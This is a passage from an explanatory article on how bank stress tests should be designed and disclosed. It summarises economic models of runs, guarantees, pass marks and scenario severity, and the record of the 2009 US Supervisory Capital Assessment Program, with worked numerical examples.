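| Limited | 30 sound, 10 weak | 15 sound, 45 weak | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Maximal | 45 sound, 15 weak | 40 weak | 48 | 7.4 | 3.7 |

The maximal test is more informative even though it catches fewer weak banks. It fails 73 percent of weak banks (*p_b*), against 82 percent for the limited test, but it passes 100 percent of sound banks (*p_g*), against 67 percent. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues therefore measure disclosure by how far the grades spread investors' beliefs, on a scale from 0 for no test to 1 for complete disclosure. The limited test scores 0.24 and the maximal test 0.55. Even the maximal test lets some weak banks pass, because exposing more of them would cause runs without helping any sound bank borrow.

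### What guarantees change

The last two columns of the table add a government that can guarantee deposits. A guarantee stops the run on an exposed bank, which can then keep its assets and invest. The government has to cover a weak bank's shortfall of 0.6 whenever its project fails, which costs 0.48 per bank on average, or 19.2 for the 40 exposed banks.

The payments only move money from taxpayers to depositors. The economy loses because taxes discourage work and investment. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues set this loss at γΨ², where Ψ is the sum raised, so raising twice as much quadruples it. A low γ represents strong public finances, because the government can raise money with little harm.

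When γ is 0.02, guaranteeing the 40 banks does 7.4 of damage, so the government is better off with the limited test, under which it loses only 6. When γ is 0.01, the damage is 3.7 and the government chooses the maximal test. The main result of *Runs versus Lemons* is that a government with a lower γ chooses a more revealing test. Without guarantees, neither government would choose the maximal test, because the loss would be 48.

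When more banks are sound, a maximal test exposes fewer weak ones and the guarantees cost less. In the example, the government with the stronger finances chooses the maximal test if more than about 26 banks in 100 are sound, while the other does so only above about 51. Neither tests once 75 in 100 are sound, because lending then works without a test.

The discussion so far has assumed that the government knows how many banks are sound, but in a crisis it has to design the test before it finds out. Suppose it commits to the maximal test for 45 sound banks and only 25 turn out to be sound. The test then exposes about 55 banks instead of 40, and lending stays frozen because only 55 percent of the banks with the good grade are sound. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues describe strong public finances as insurance against such an outcome. For a version of the model in which sound banks always pass,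 they prove that the option of guaranteeing deposits never reduces how much a government discloses.

### How a richer government can spend less

Governments can also guarantee banks' new borrowing. These credit guarantees restart lending without revealing which banks are weak, so a government that fears runs may use them instead of an informative stress test. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues find that a government that avoids the test can spend more on average, a result they call the paradox of fiscal capacity.

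In a simplified example, a revealing test costs the government 2 nine times in ten, when it exposes few banks, and 40 one time in ten, for an average of 5.8. A government that reveals nothing has to spend 10 on credit guarantees every time, and projects worth another 1 still go unfunded.

With γ at 0.01, the test does average damage of 0.01 × (0.9 × 2² + 0.1 × 40²) = 1.6. Revealing nothing does damage of 0.01 × 10² + 1 = 2, so the government runs the test. With γ at 0.02, the test does damage of 3.3 and revealing nothing does 3, so the government reveals nothing. This poorer government spends 10 on average, compared with 5.8 for the richer one, to avoid the risk of a bill of 40 that it could hardly afford.

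The paradox is possible, but it is not a general result. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues demonstrate it by computing one case, in which the government is very averse to risk and two possible states of the banking system are equally likely. They expect it to occur when runs are rare but costly. They also conclude that rules meant to save public money by limiting governments' freedom to support banks may lead governments to disclose less and spend more on supporting credit.

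### The cases behind the model

Faria-e-Castro and colleagues begin by contrasting American and European tests. In May 2009, with public capital already set aside, the Federal Reserve published the results of the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), which most observers credit with restoring some confidence. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) ran a test in 2009 but withheld the results. It published the results of its 2010 test, which was limited in scope, especially in its treatment of government debt. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues suggest that a rigorous test was too risky for individual European governments without a credible backstop.

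By 2014 the euro area had a joint rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, and the European Central Bank had a programme for buying the bonds of governments in difficulty. That year the central bank carried out an asset quality review, which checked whether banks' assets were worth the values in their accounts. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues judge it much more rigorous than the earlier tests and "probably on par" with the American ones.

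They built the model with these cases in view, so its agreement with the cases is not an independent test. Other things besides public money had changed by 2014. A different institution was in charge, it could learn from the earlier European tests, and the worst of the crisis had passed.

Germany's reluctance to publish the 2010 results does not fit the model easily either, because Germany could borrow more cheaply than Spain, which wanted them published. The model can explain this if investors already trusted German banks, because it predicts no disclosure where lending works. But nobody can directly observe how sound investors thought a country's banks were, or how much harm extra taxes would have done there, so the model can fit many different histories.

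The model treats public finances and the condition of the banks as separate, but each affects the other. A banking crisis can ruin a government's finances, so a country that tests its banks timidly may have weak finances because its banks are weak.

The 2015 working-paper version of Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon's *Runs versus Lemons* adds that weak governments often choose mild crisis scenarios. It argues that results usually leak, so a government that fears bad news is better off not producing it. This is a plausible explanation for why regulators would be lenient in how severe they make a test instead of in what they publish. The European test of 2009 doesn't fit this argument well, since CEBS produced results and withheld them.

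### When the verdict has to lead to new capital

The government in *Runs versus Lemons* cannot order a bank to raise capital, as supervisors usually do when a bank fails a stress test. *Stress Testing and Bank Lending* (Shapiro and Zeng, 2020) centres on this order. In its model, a bank that fails must raise capital from private investors, who are not always willing to supply it. Deposits are fully insured, so there are no runs. A test is informative if the regulator fails banks with bad loans and passes banks with good ones.

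The regulator tests the same bank twice, and the bank doesn't know what kind of regulator it faces. One kind always passes banks, another always fails them, and a third weighs the cost of a default against the cost of new capital. The bank uses the first result to guess which kind it faces, then decides whether to make a risky loan before the second test.

The idea that a regulator's actions reveal its intentions comes partly from a 2015 model by Joel Shapiro and David Skeie. As Shapiro and Zeng summarise it, a regulator may bail out a bank to prevent runs, or leave a weak bank alone to discourage risk-taking. Depositors and banks watch the same actions, so evidence that the regulator is willing to inject capital calms depositors but may also encourage banks to gamble.

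In Shapiro and Zeng's model, the regulator may distort the first test to influence the bank's next decision. A regulator that wants more lending may pass a bank that should fail, to appear lenient, while one that worries about excessive risk may fail a bank that should pass, to appear strict. The regulator tests accurately if it cares little whether the bank makes the next risky loan.

A stress test can stay too tough because banks expect it to be. Suppose the regulator wants less risk and a bank expects the regulator to fail even sound banks. The bank will then take a pass as strong evidence that the regulator is lenient, and will make the risky loan. So the regulator fails sound banks to prevent this. If the bank had expected an accurate test, a pass would have been weaker evidence of leniency, and the regulator could have passed sound banks without prompting the risky loan.

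A test can become too soft in the same way. Suppose the bank expects that a regulator who wants more lending will pass weak banks. It then takes a fail as a sign that the regulator is strict and stops lending, which gives the regulator a reason to pass weak banks. Shapiro and Zeng show that when a distorted outcome and an accurate one are both possible, the accurate one is better for society.

They also find that tests become less informative when banks have more trouble raising capital. Suppose a weak bank's default would cost society 10 on average, and the capital to prevent it would cost 4 because investors give up other uses for their money. Failing the weak bank gains society 6 if the bank is certain to find capital, but only 1.5 on average if it finds capital one time in four. A regulator that values a lenient reputation at 3 would fail the bank in the first case and pass it in the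 second. Failing a sound bank wastes 4 if the bank is certain to find capital, but only 1 on average if it finds capital one time in four, so a regulator that values a strict reputation at 3 would fail a sound bank only in the second case.

The regulators in Shapiro and Zeng's model distort their verdicts because the verdicts have so little effect, while the government in *Runs versus Lemons* limits disclosure because it would do too much harm. Public money might solve both problems, but this is only an inference for Shapiro and Zeng's model, in which capital comes from private investors. If a government always supplied capital, a fail would have more effect. But if that capital were cheap, a fail would also cost the bank's owners much less, and in the model they avoid risky loans partly because a fail would shrink their share of the bank.

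Shapiro and Zeng also offer a different explanation for soft European tests. They accept that a lack of public money may explain why the tests during the crisis were soft, but suggest that in later years the authorities wanted banks to lend more because the recovery was slow. A regulator with that aim might run a soft test even with ample public funds.

### Whether the findings still matter

A guarantee that makes it safe to publish bad test results might also make the results unimportant, depending on whom it protects. In the example of 100 banks, the government protects the depositors of the 40 exposed banks, so they no longer need to care about the grades. The new lenders have no protection, and they lend to the other 60 banks because of their good grades. The guarantee therefore prevents the harm that publishing the results would cause while keeping them useful to new lenders.

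If the government also protects new lenders, the grades can lose their value. Suppose a very rich government, with γ at 0.001, can guarantee new loans but not deposits. It can guarantee loans to all 100 banks at 25 percent interest without a test. It gains 0.4 on each of the 45 sound banks and loses 1.2 on each of the 55 weak ones, a net cost of 48. The tax damage is 2.3, less than the 6 lost under the limited test.

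The limited test would not save the richer government anything. Only the 60 banks with the bad grade would need a guarantee after it, but 45 of them are weak, so the guarantees would again cost 48. With γ at 0.01, guaranteeing every bank would cause 23 of damage, so the poorer government does better with the limited test and, in this example, has more use for a test than the richer one.

Faria-e-Castro and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in an appendix. When credit guarantees are the government's only tool, stronger public finances lead to more disclosure in some cases and less in others. When they compute a case with both deposit and credit guarantees, stronger public finances again lead to more disclosure. Their main result therefore depends on the government being able to protect the people who might run, not just on it having spare money.

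This makes the evidence from actual tests harder to interpret, because a general fall in banks' borrowing costs could come from either the published results or a promise of public money made at about the same time. In Goldstein and Leitner's view, publication in 2009 mainly made the American guarantee credible, which would mean that most of the fall came from the money. Differences between banks help separate the two effects. If investors used the grades, banks with good results should have been able to borrow more cheaply, without a guarantee, than banks with bad ones. If investors relied on the government to support every bank, borrowing costs should have fallen most at the banks that looked weakest before the test, whatever their grades.

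## Formal models of how hard a test should be and how finely to grade

A supervisor that has decided to publish results still has to choose how harsh to make the scenario, where to set the pass mark and how many grades to give. Economists who model these choices reach different answers. In some models the best test passes some weak banks, and in another it fails some strong ones. In one model without grades, the best scenario is the one from which the supervisor would learn most.

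### Investors who expect each other to leave

When a run is possible, investors have to guess what other investors will do, unlike in the example of 40 banks. *Adversarial coordination and public information design* (Inostroza and Pavan, 2025) models a supervisor who expects investors to leave whenever they could reasonably either stay or leave.

Suppose 100 banks pass a test (the numbers are invented). Fifty are solid and survive whatever investors do. The other 50 are shaky and survive if at least 40 percent of their investors stay. Investors stay if they think the bank has at least a 60 percent chance of surviving. If they know only that the bank passed, each of them can imagine all the others leaving. Only the solid half would survive that. This gives the bank a 50 percent chance, which is too low, so everybody leaves.

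Suppose investors also have private information. At a solid bank, 70 percent of investors have heard good news, and at a shaky bank 45 percent have. An investor who has heard good news puts the probability that the bank is solid at 61 percent (70 out of 115) and stays whatever the others do. An investor who has heard bad news puts it at 35 percent, but knows that even at a shaky bank 45 percent of investors have heard good news and will stay. That is enough for the bank to survive, so this investor stays too, and all 100 banks survive.

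If the supervisor published which banks were solid, investors in a shaky bank would all know it was shaky, and each could again expect the others to leave. Inostroza and Pavan prove that, in general, the best test makes all investors in a bank act alike but leaves them with different opinions about how strong the bank is.

The proof starts from any test and adds an announcement of whether the bank would survive the worst reaction to that test. Investors who hear that it would survive can rule out every case in which they would have lost money by staying, so each is more willing to stay and knows that the others are too. The same banks fail as before, but now every investor leaves the banks that fail and stays with those that survive.

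### When two grades are enough

If good private news always makes investors more optimistic about a bank, the supervisor only needs to announce whether the bank passed or failed. An investor who was more optimistic than another before the announcement remains more optimistic afterward, so further detail doesn't help the supervisor.

Inostroza and Pavan also construct a case in which the condition does not hold. A bank's strength lies anywhere between −1 and 2, and the bank survives if the share of investors who stay is greater than 1 minus its strength. A bank above 1 therefore survives even if every investor leaves, and a bank below 0 fails even if they all stay. If the supervisor passes every bank above 0 and publishes nothing else, investors know that half the passing banks would survive if everyone left. They need slightly better odds than that to stay, so in the worst case they all leave.

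The supervisor can save every bank above 0 by also announcing whether a passing bank's strength is close to 1. Each investor has one of two private signals. The first is more encouraging for banks close to 1, and the second is more encouraging for the other passing banks. In both groups, investors with the more encouraging signal are confident enough to stay without relying on the others, who then follow. It is hard to think of private news about a real bank that changes its meaning like this, so the example probably doesn't undermine the case for two grades.

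The model also assumes a crowd of small investors. Alonso and Zachariadis (2021), in *Persuading Large Investors*, point out that other banks, pension funds or sovereign wealth funds often rescue a large bank. In their model, two such investors must both invest to save a bank, and the best test rarely determines what both will do. If they are pessimistic beforehand, the supervisor exposes some of the bad banks and otherwise leaves each investor to rely on its own research. If they are moderately optimistic, the good result persuades both to invest whatever their own research shows, but the other result leaves each unsure whether the other will invest.

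### A test that fails some stronger banks

Even a test with only two grades need not have an ordinary pass mark. Inostroza and Pavan show that a supervisor can sometimes save more banks by passing some weaker banks and failing some stronger ones. (Goldstein and Leitner's regulator may do the same when shocks are rare and large, but there the reason is that insurance helps the weaker banks more.)

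If investors have precise private information and the supervisor passes a wide band of fairly weak banks, a run becomes possible again, because investors in one of these banks can tell that it is in the band and that the other investors can tell too. The supervisor can pass more banks in total by passing only thin slices of the band and failing the banks in between. Investors whose information is slightly inaccurate then cannot be sure which slice their bank is in, so they never become jointly certain that it is weak.

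This complication affects only the weaker banks. Investors who need a 60 percent chance that the bank survives will stay in a bank of strength 0.6 even if they think any share of investors, from none to all, is equally likely to withdraw. When private information is precise, the supervisor can pass practically every bank above that level.

An ordinary pass mark is best if good private news always counts in a bank's favor and two further conditions hold. Investors' information has to be vague enough that a doubtful investor cannot rule out that the bank is beyond saving. The supervisor also has to value saving a stronger bank sufficiently more than saving a weaker one. For strengths θ₀ < θ₁, where both banks would default if only the investors with better news than *x* stayed, the condition is:

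*B*(θ₁) / *B*(θ₀) > [*p*(*x*|θ₁) *ℓ*(θ₁)] / [*p*(*x*|θ₀) *ℓ*(θ₀)]

*B* is the benefit of saving the bank, *ℓ* is what an investor loses if the bank defaults, and *p* is the probability of private information *x* at a bank of that strength. The right-hand side compares the banks by how much passing each one would add to a doubtful investor's reasons for leaving. A supervisor that only wants as few defaults as possible values saving every bank equally, so the left-hand side is 1 and the condition can fail.

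*Market Information in Banking Supervision* (Ding, Guembel and Ozanne, 2024) rules out tests that fail a bank with more capital than one that passes, a result that a supervisor would find hard to explain. It treats a stress test as a series of increasingly harsh scenarios, so a bank that survives a harsh one has also survived the milder ones.

### Leaving some errors for the market to catch

In the persuasion example, the supervisor passed weak banks because it wanted them funded and investors did not. Ding and colleagues give a different argument for leniency, in which the supervisor and the bank's creditors both want good banks to get loans and bad banks to be refused them.

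In the model, half the banks are good. Each bank must renew a loan of 1 to make an investment, which earns more than 1 on average at a good bank and nothing at a bad one. The test measures a bank's resilience, which is the chance, from 0 to 1, that the bank is good. If creditors need a 60 percent chance that a bank is good before they renew its loan, and they have no other information, the supervisor does best with a pass mark of 0.6.

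The result changes when a speculator can pay for research and trade in the bank's shares before creditors decide. The speculator investigates only banks that pass. A bank that fails gets no loan, and its shares are then worthless whether it is good or bad, so a trader cannot profit from finding out. The market may therefore expose a bad bank that passed, but it will not rescue a good bank that failed. The supervisor responds by lowering the pass mark, which lets the market look at banks near the margin. If *m* is the chance creditors require and τ is the cost of research, the best pass mark *s* solves:

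*s* = *m* − (1 − *s*)² [*s* − (3*m* − 1)/2] / 4τ

If *m* is 0.6 and τ is 0.1, both invented values, the pass mark falls to 0.53. The table uses Ding and colleagues' formulas to show the effect on 100 good and 100 bad banks. A funded good bank gains 0.67 and a funded bad bank loses 1.

| Pass mark | Good banks that pass | Bad banks that pass | Bad banks the market exposes | Net gain with a speculator | Net gain without one |
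|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 64 | 16 | 5 | 32.0 | 26.7 |
| 0.53 | 72 | 22 | 7 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

The lenient test funds eight more good banks but also four more bad ones. Leniency helps only if someone checks the banks that pass, and in this example it helps little.

One pass grade also works better than two. If the supervisor splits the pass into moderate and strong, creditors charge the moderate banks a higher interest rate. This leaves less for shareholders, so the speculator has less to gain from research. A strong pass leaves too little uncertainty to be worth investigating.

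Ding and colleagues assume for simplicity that a failed bank's shares are worthless, whether the bank is good or bad. They say the argument only needs the shares' value to depend less on the bank's true condition than it did before. A real bank that fails a stress test usually stays open and raises capital, and investors may still profit from researching it. Ding and colleagues suggest comparing measures of informed trading in banks that did badly and banks that did well, but know of no study that has done so.

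The best test also depends on the supervisor's powers and on how willing creditors are to lend. If the supervisor can shut or fund banks at no cost using its own information, the best test reveals nothing, because public results only reduce the speculator's reward for research. If creditors are much more reluctant to lend than the supervisor would like, a pass mark low enough to suit the supervisor makes loans so expensive that research is no longer profitable. The supervisor may then do better with a stricter test than it would choose without a speculator.

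### Failing some strong banks

A supervisor can hide weak banks among strong ones by passing weak banks or by failing strong ones. Orlov, Zryumov and Skrzypacz (2023), in *The Design of Macroprudential Stress Tests*, find that a supervisor that tests only once should choose a scenario harsh enough to fail every weak bank and some strong ones, which limits the stigma of failing.

Ding and colleagues trace this result to the assumption that the cost of distress rises faster than a bank's losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cost is the square of the shortfall in a bank's capital. If only weak banks fail the test, investors give them bad terms for new capital, and each ends up 4 short, at a cost of 16. If one strong bank fails for every weak one, investors who cannot tell them apart offer both the same terms. Each might then end up 2 short, so the pair's total shortfall is still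 4 but its total cost is 8.

The strong bank loses from this, as it does when banks insure one another in Goldstein and Leitner's model. The supervisor chooses to have false fails but no false passes. Ding and colleagues' supervisor lowers the pass mark because nobody corrects the mistake when a good bank fails the test. Orlov and colleagues' supervisor can accept such mistakes because a bank that fails gets more capital instead of losing its loans. The two models reach different conclusions about severity largely because failing has different consequences in each.

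A supervisor does even better if it can act twice. Under what Orlov and colleagues call natural conditions, it first makes banks raise capital as a precaution and then runs a test that fails only the weak ones. They compare this sequence with the American government's purchases of bank shares under the Troubled Asset Relief Program in 2008, followed by the SCAP in 2009. The order matches, but the government bought the shares during a panic, months before it announced a test.

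In an earlier working paper, *Design of Macro-prudential Stress Tests*, Orlov, Zryumov and Skrzypacz study the danger that banks with similar assets will all have to sell them at once. When this danger is low, the regulator bases capital requirements on everything it knows. When it is high, the regulator reveals less and sets a capital requirement for all banks. In most of the models of runs and insurance, the regulator should instead disclose more in a crisis than in calm times, but in those models it cannot order banks to raise capital.

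### Testing in order to learn

*Designing Stress Scenarios* (Parlatore and Philippon, 2023) models a supervisor who wants to learn how exposed each bank is to each risk so that it can act on the results. Nothing in the model depends on whether the supervisor publishes them. The paper also separates a scenario's severity from the strictness of the requirement. A 9 percent hurdle after a mild scenario can require the same starting capital as a 7 percent hurdle after a harsher one.

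The supervisor begins with an estimate of a bank's exposure and a measure of how unsure it is. It sets a scenario and asks the bank for its projected loss. The answer contains an error, because the bank's models are imperfect. The supervisor then updates its estimate with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining an earlier estimate with a noisy measurement:

New estimate = old estimate + *K* × (reported loss − expected loss)

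For one bank and one risk, the weight the supervisor puts on the test result is *K* = *sv* / (*s*²*v* + *e*), where *s* is the scenario's severity, *v* is the variance of the supervisor's estimate before the test and *e* is the variance of the bank's error. The test reduces the variance of the supervisor's estimate to *ve* / (*s*²*v* + *e*).

Suppose the supervisor estimates that a bank loses 2 for each unit of severity in a property slump, and the estimate has a variance of 1. It sets a severity of 2 and expects a loss of 4, but the bank reports 7. If the error variance is 4, *K* is 2/8, or 0.25, so the supervisor raises its estimate by a quarter of the difference between 7 and 4, from 2 to 2.75. The variance of the estimate falls to 0.5.

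A scenario of intermediate severity is the most useful. The supervisor learns little from a mild scenario because the error hides the effect of the bank's exposure. A very harsh one magnifies that effect, but it takes the bank's models far beyond the data behind them, so the errors grow. In the example, if the error variance is 2 at a severity of 1 and 36 at a severity of 4, the supervisor's variance falls only to 0.67 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

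The same steps apply with many banks and risks, but with tables of numbers in place of single numbers. One bank's report can then change the supervisor's estimate for another bank if the supervisor expects the two to have similar exposures. Shared risks therefore deserve a larger place in the scenario, as do risks the supervisor is unsure about. A risk to which banks are clearly very exposed may deserve a smaller place, because the supervisor would act against it whatever the test showed.

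The value of this knowledge depends on what the supervisor can do with it. In Parlatore and Philippon's example, a bank is exposed to two equally dangerous risks, and the two exposures always add up to the same total. The capital the bank needs depends only on that total, so a supervisor that can only set capital requirements gains nothing from a test. But a supervisor that can also limit one kind of lending needs to know how the total is split between the two risks.

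Parlatore and Philippon estimated the size of the difference by fitting the model to American data, including the results of the 2015 stress test, with economic growth and property prices as the two risks. When the supervisor could change only capital requirements, the information was worth less than 7 percent of the benefit of making bank capital a tenth cheaper. With targeted remedies, it was worth roughly ten times as much. The calculation treats the banking system as one representative bank and covers only losses on loans. It leaves out trading losses and interest rates, where banks' exposures may be hardest to guess.

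Parlatore and Philippon also assume that banks answer truthfully. They argue that a bank could hardly get its many modellers to coordinate a lie, and that a supervisor can allow for an average bias. They accept that staff are more likely to recheck a model that projects a large loss than one that projects a small loss.

### Different scenarios for the same banks

Ten hypothetical banks, each with capital of 10 and risk-weighted assets of 100, face a hurdle of 5 percent. Six are sound, meaning they could survive a recession and a fall in bond prices at the same time. The table shows the capital ratio each would have left.

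| Banks | After a recession | After a fall in bond prices | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 sound banks | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| 1 bank weak on loans | 4% | 9% | 3% |
| 2 banks weak on bonds | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| 1 bank weak on both | 4% | 4% | −2% |

Investors know how many banks are of each type but not which bank is which, and they lend if at least 75 percent of the banks that pass are sound. A supervisor that wants to get as many banks funded as possible chooses the recession scenario. Eight banks pass, and investors fund all of them because six are sound. Seven banks would get funding under the bond scenario and six under the combined scenario.

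Suppose the supervisor already knows from loan records which two banks are weak on loans. It also knows that three banks hold dangerous bonds, but not which three. If it wants to learn, it chooses the fall in bond prices, because it would learn nothing new from the recession. It can then order the three banks to sell or insure their bonds. The combined scenario would also identify them, but with larger errors because it is harsher.

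If the supervisor could only set a capital requirement for the banking system as a whole, the bond scenario would not help it either, because the ten banks lose a total of 25 on bonds no matter which three hold the dangerous ones.

The supervisor could try to have both by publishing the recession results and running the bond scenario privately. But once it ordered three banks to sell their bonds, investors would learn which banks they were, unless it kept the orders secret too.

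### What a defense of leniency needs

As in the persuasion example, leniency works only if the supervisor keeps to the test it announced. In Ding and colleagues' model, the supervisor announces a pass mark of 0.53. Once creditors and the speculator have reacted to that mark, the supervisor would gain by quietly passing banks down to about 0.50, because the market would still expose about a third of the bad ones. Investors who expect this will treat a pass as weaker evidence and charge more, which leaves the speculator less reason to do research. A supervisor that tests only to learn, as in Parlatore and Philippon's model, has no such reason to depart from its announced test.

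Investors also need to know what the test covered. In the example of ten banks, an investor who wrongly believes that the published recession test included bonds will assume all eight passing banks are sound, and will lend to the two with dangerous bonds at the same interest rate as to the others.

Ding and colleagues' defense also requires outsiders who can find the supervisor's mistakes and profit from doing so. Unlisted banks have no traded shares for speculators to bet on, so Ding and colleagues conclude that listed banks should face a more lenient test. The market's check can also disappear in a crisis. American regulators restricted short selling of bank shares (betting that their price will fall) during the 2007–09 crisis, and several European regulators did so in 2011. Ding and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Beber and Pagano, which found that such bans made prices absorb news more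 slowly. A supervisor that bans short selling while running a lenient test makes it harder for the market to expose the weak banks it has passed.

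## The official record of the 2009 US test

In 2009, American supervisors tested the country's largest banks during a crisis and published the results for each bank by name. Economists often cite this test, the SCAP, as the standard example of one that worked.

The Treasury announced the test on 10 February, supervisors began it on 25 February, and the Federal Reserve published the results on 7 May. The test covered all 19 American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with assets above $100 billion. Together they held two thirds of the assets in the US banking system and more than half of the loans. The group included an insurer, MetLife, and a car lender, GMAC.

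### Two scenarios and two hurdles

*The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), a design paper the Federal Reserve published two weeks before the results, describes the two scenarios that supervisors wrote for 2009 and 2010. The baseline averaged three sets of private forecasts. The "more adverse" scenario had a deeper and longer recession, with unemployment averaging 10.3 percent in 2010 and house prices falling by more than a quarter over the two years.

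The banks first estimated their own losses. Supervisors gave them a range of loss rates for each type of loan, such as 3 to 4 percent for the safest mortgages and 21 to 28 percent for subprime ones, and demanded strong evidence from any bank that used a lower rate. More than 150 supervisors, economists and analysts then checked the estimates against their own and changed many of them. Where supervisors expected lower revenue than the bank did, they used their own figure. The five firms with the largest trading operations also had to assume that market prices would repeat their moves of the second half of 2008.

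The test counted losses on loans that a bank meant to hold until repayment only if borrowers were likely to miss payments, not if the loans' market price fell. This resembles leaving Bank A's bonds out of the scenario. The rule mattered because such loans made up most of the assets at most of the 19 firms. The Federal Reserve warned that its results were not comparable with those of a test that valued the loans at market prices.

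The test had two hurdles for the end of 2010. Tier 1 capital, which includes preferred shares, had to be at least 6 percent of risk-weighted assets. Tier 1 common capital, which excludes them, had to be at least 4 percent. Preferred shares usually pay a fixed dividend and bear losses only after common shares have.

### The results, bank by bank

The Federal Reserve's results paper (2009) estimated that the 19 firms would lose $599 billion over two years in the more adverse scenario. They would lose 9.1 percent of their loans, a larger share than American banks lost in the worst two years of the 1930s. Revenue and reserves would cover $363 billion of the $599 billion.

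Nearly every firm cleared the 6 percent hurdle for Tier 1 capital, but ten fell short of the 4 percent hurdle for common capital, by $185 billion in total. The results therefore depended heavily on the choice of hurdle. At the end of 2008, Citigroup had a higher Tier 1 ratio than JPMorgan Chase, 11.9 percent against 10.2, but its common capital was only 2.3 percent of risk-weighted assets, against JPMorgan's 6.5. The supervisors found that Citigroup needed $92.6 billion more capital and JPMorgan needed none.

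| Bank | Common capital ratio, end of 2008 | Losses in the adverse scenario ($bn) | Capital needed, as of end of 2008 ($bn) | Capital needed after adjustments ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 4.6% | 136.6 | 46.5 | 33.9 |
| Wells Fargo | 3.1% | 86.1 | 17.3 | 13.7 |
| GMAC | 6.4% | 9.2 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Citigroup | 2.3% | 104.7 | 92.6 | 5.5 |
| Regions | 6.5% | 9.2 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| SunTrust | 5.8% | 11.8 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
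| KeyCorp | 5.6% | 6.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Morgan Stanley | 5.7% | 19.7 | 8.3 | 1.8 |
| Fifth Third | 4.4% | 9.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| PNC | 4.7% | 18.8 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 185.0 | 74.6 |

An outsider could roughly reproduce some of these figures. In the test, Regions, a bank based in Alabama, started with $7.6 billion of common capital, lost $9.2 billion and had $3.3 billion of other resources, which left $1.7 billion. It needed 4 percent of its risk-weighted assets, or $4.7 billion, so it was about $3 billion short. The Federal Reserve put the shortfall at $2.9 billion. The same calculation for Citigroup gives a shortfall of $73 billion, about $20 billion less than the official figure. The calculation leaves out taxes, dividends on preferred shares and assets that new accounting rules were about to bring onto banks' balance sheets. The Federal Reserve allowed for these but did not publish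 the amounts for each bank.

For each of the 19 firms, the Federal Reserve published losses in eight categories, loss rates on five kinds of loan, the income and reserves available to cover losses, and the capital needed. It did not publish the capital ratio each bank would have after the hypothetical crisis. It listed nine banks as having "No Need" of more capital, without showing how easily each had cleared the hurdle. It also kept the results under the baseline scenario confidential. Raising capital to cover a shortfall in that scenario would have been hard to present as a precaution against unlikely events.

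### The promise that came first

The Treasury committed to supplying capital before anyone knew the test results. Congress had authorised $700 billion for the Troubled Asset Relief Program in October 2008, and the Treasury had already spent $216 billion of it on preferred shares in the 19 firms. An early 2009 note from the law firm Sheppard Mullin, *What's New with the Financial Stability Plan*, put the remaining money at $398.8 billion, but the government's other plans for it were expected to cost far more.

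On 23 February, the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and three other agencies promised that the government would provide any capital banks needed but could not raise from private investors. They also promised to "preserve the viability of systemically important financial institutions". Two days later, in *The Capital Assistance Program and Its Role in the Financial Stability Plan*, the Treasury gave banks six months to raise any missing capital privately before taking public money.

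The terms made public capital useful as insurance but unattractive if a bank's share price rose. The Treasury would buy preferred shares paying 9 percent a year, which the bank could convert into common shares at 10 percent below their price on 9 February. For a bank whose shares traded at $10 that day, the conversion price was $9. The bank could still issue shares to the government at $9 if the market price later fell to $4, but it would do better to sell new shares to private investors if the price rose to $15.

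The *Joint statement by Federal Reserve, Treasury, FDIC, and OCC* (Geithner, Bernanke and colleagues, 2009) offered each bank capital worth up to 2 percent of its risk-weighted assets on these terms, or more on request. Seven of the ten banks that fell short needed less than 2 percent.

### Who supplied the capital

On 9 November, the deadline, the Federal Reserve (2009) announced that nine of the ten banks had the capital they needed. The ten together had added more than $77 billion of common capital. Of this, $39 billion came from issuing new shares and similar securities, $23 billion from converting preferred shares into common ones, and $9 billion from selling businesses and assets. New money from investors made up only about half of the total, since conversions change who bears losses first but bring in no cash.

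GMAC was the exception, receiving $3.79 billion of new public money from the government's programme for the car industry, according to the trade magazine F&I and Showroom. The Treasury had also set up a programme to back the test, but it made no investments and the Treasury closed it in November, according to *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The banks still relied partly on public money to get through the test, because the Treasury had invested $216 billion in the 19 firms before the results came out and supervisors counted public investment as part of a bank's existing capital.

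### How severe the scenario was

The last column gives approximate figures for what happened, taken from statistics published since the test. Its house price figures use the same Case-Shiller ten-city index as the scenarios, so the two can be compared.

| | Baseline | More adverse | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, 2009 | −2.0% | −3.3% | −2.6% |
| Output, 2010 | +2.1% | +0.5% | +2.7% |
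| Average unemployment, 2009 | 8.4% | 8.9% | 9.3% |
| Average unemployment, 2010 | 8.8% | 10.3% | 9.6% |
| House prices during 2009 | −14% | −22% | −4% |
| House prices during 2010 | −4% | −7% | −0.5% |

Unemployment over the two years was close to the adverse scenario, and in 2009 it was worse than that scenario. Output fell in 2009 by more than in the baseline scenario but less than in the adverse one, then recovered faster than in either. House prices held up far better than in the baseline, which mattered most because the supervisors expected house prices to drive a large share of the losses.

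Loan losses in 2009 followed the same pattern. GAO compared them with half of the two-year loss rates that supervisors had suggested to the banks. The 19 firms lost 1.9 percent on ordinary mortgages, compared with 3.5 to 4.25 percent in the scenario, and 2.3 percent on commercial property, compared with 4.5 to 6 percent. But they lost 10.1 percent on credit cards, slightly above the scenario's 9 to 10 percent, probably because people who lose their jobs stop paying their card bills. GAO notes that losses are rarely spread evenly over time, so half of a two-year figure is a crude benchmark for one year. In several categories, GMAC lost more in 2009 alone than the test had estimated for both years.

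A good test may include a disaster that never comes, so hindsight alone is not a fair measure of its severity. In February, the Federal Reserve estimated a 10 percent chance that unemployment in 2010 would be as high as in the adverse scenario. Forecasters' own probabilities implied about a 15 percent chance that output and unemployment would both be as bad, which makes the scenario serious but hardly extreme. The loss rates that supervisors applied to it were harsher, exceeding those of the Great Depression even though unemployment in the scenario was far lower.

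### Too mild, and negotiated?

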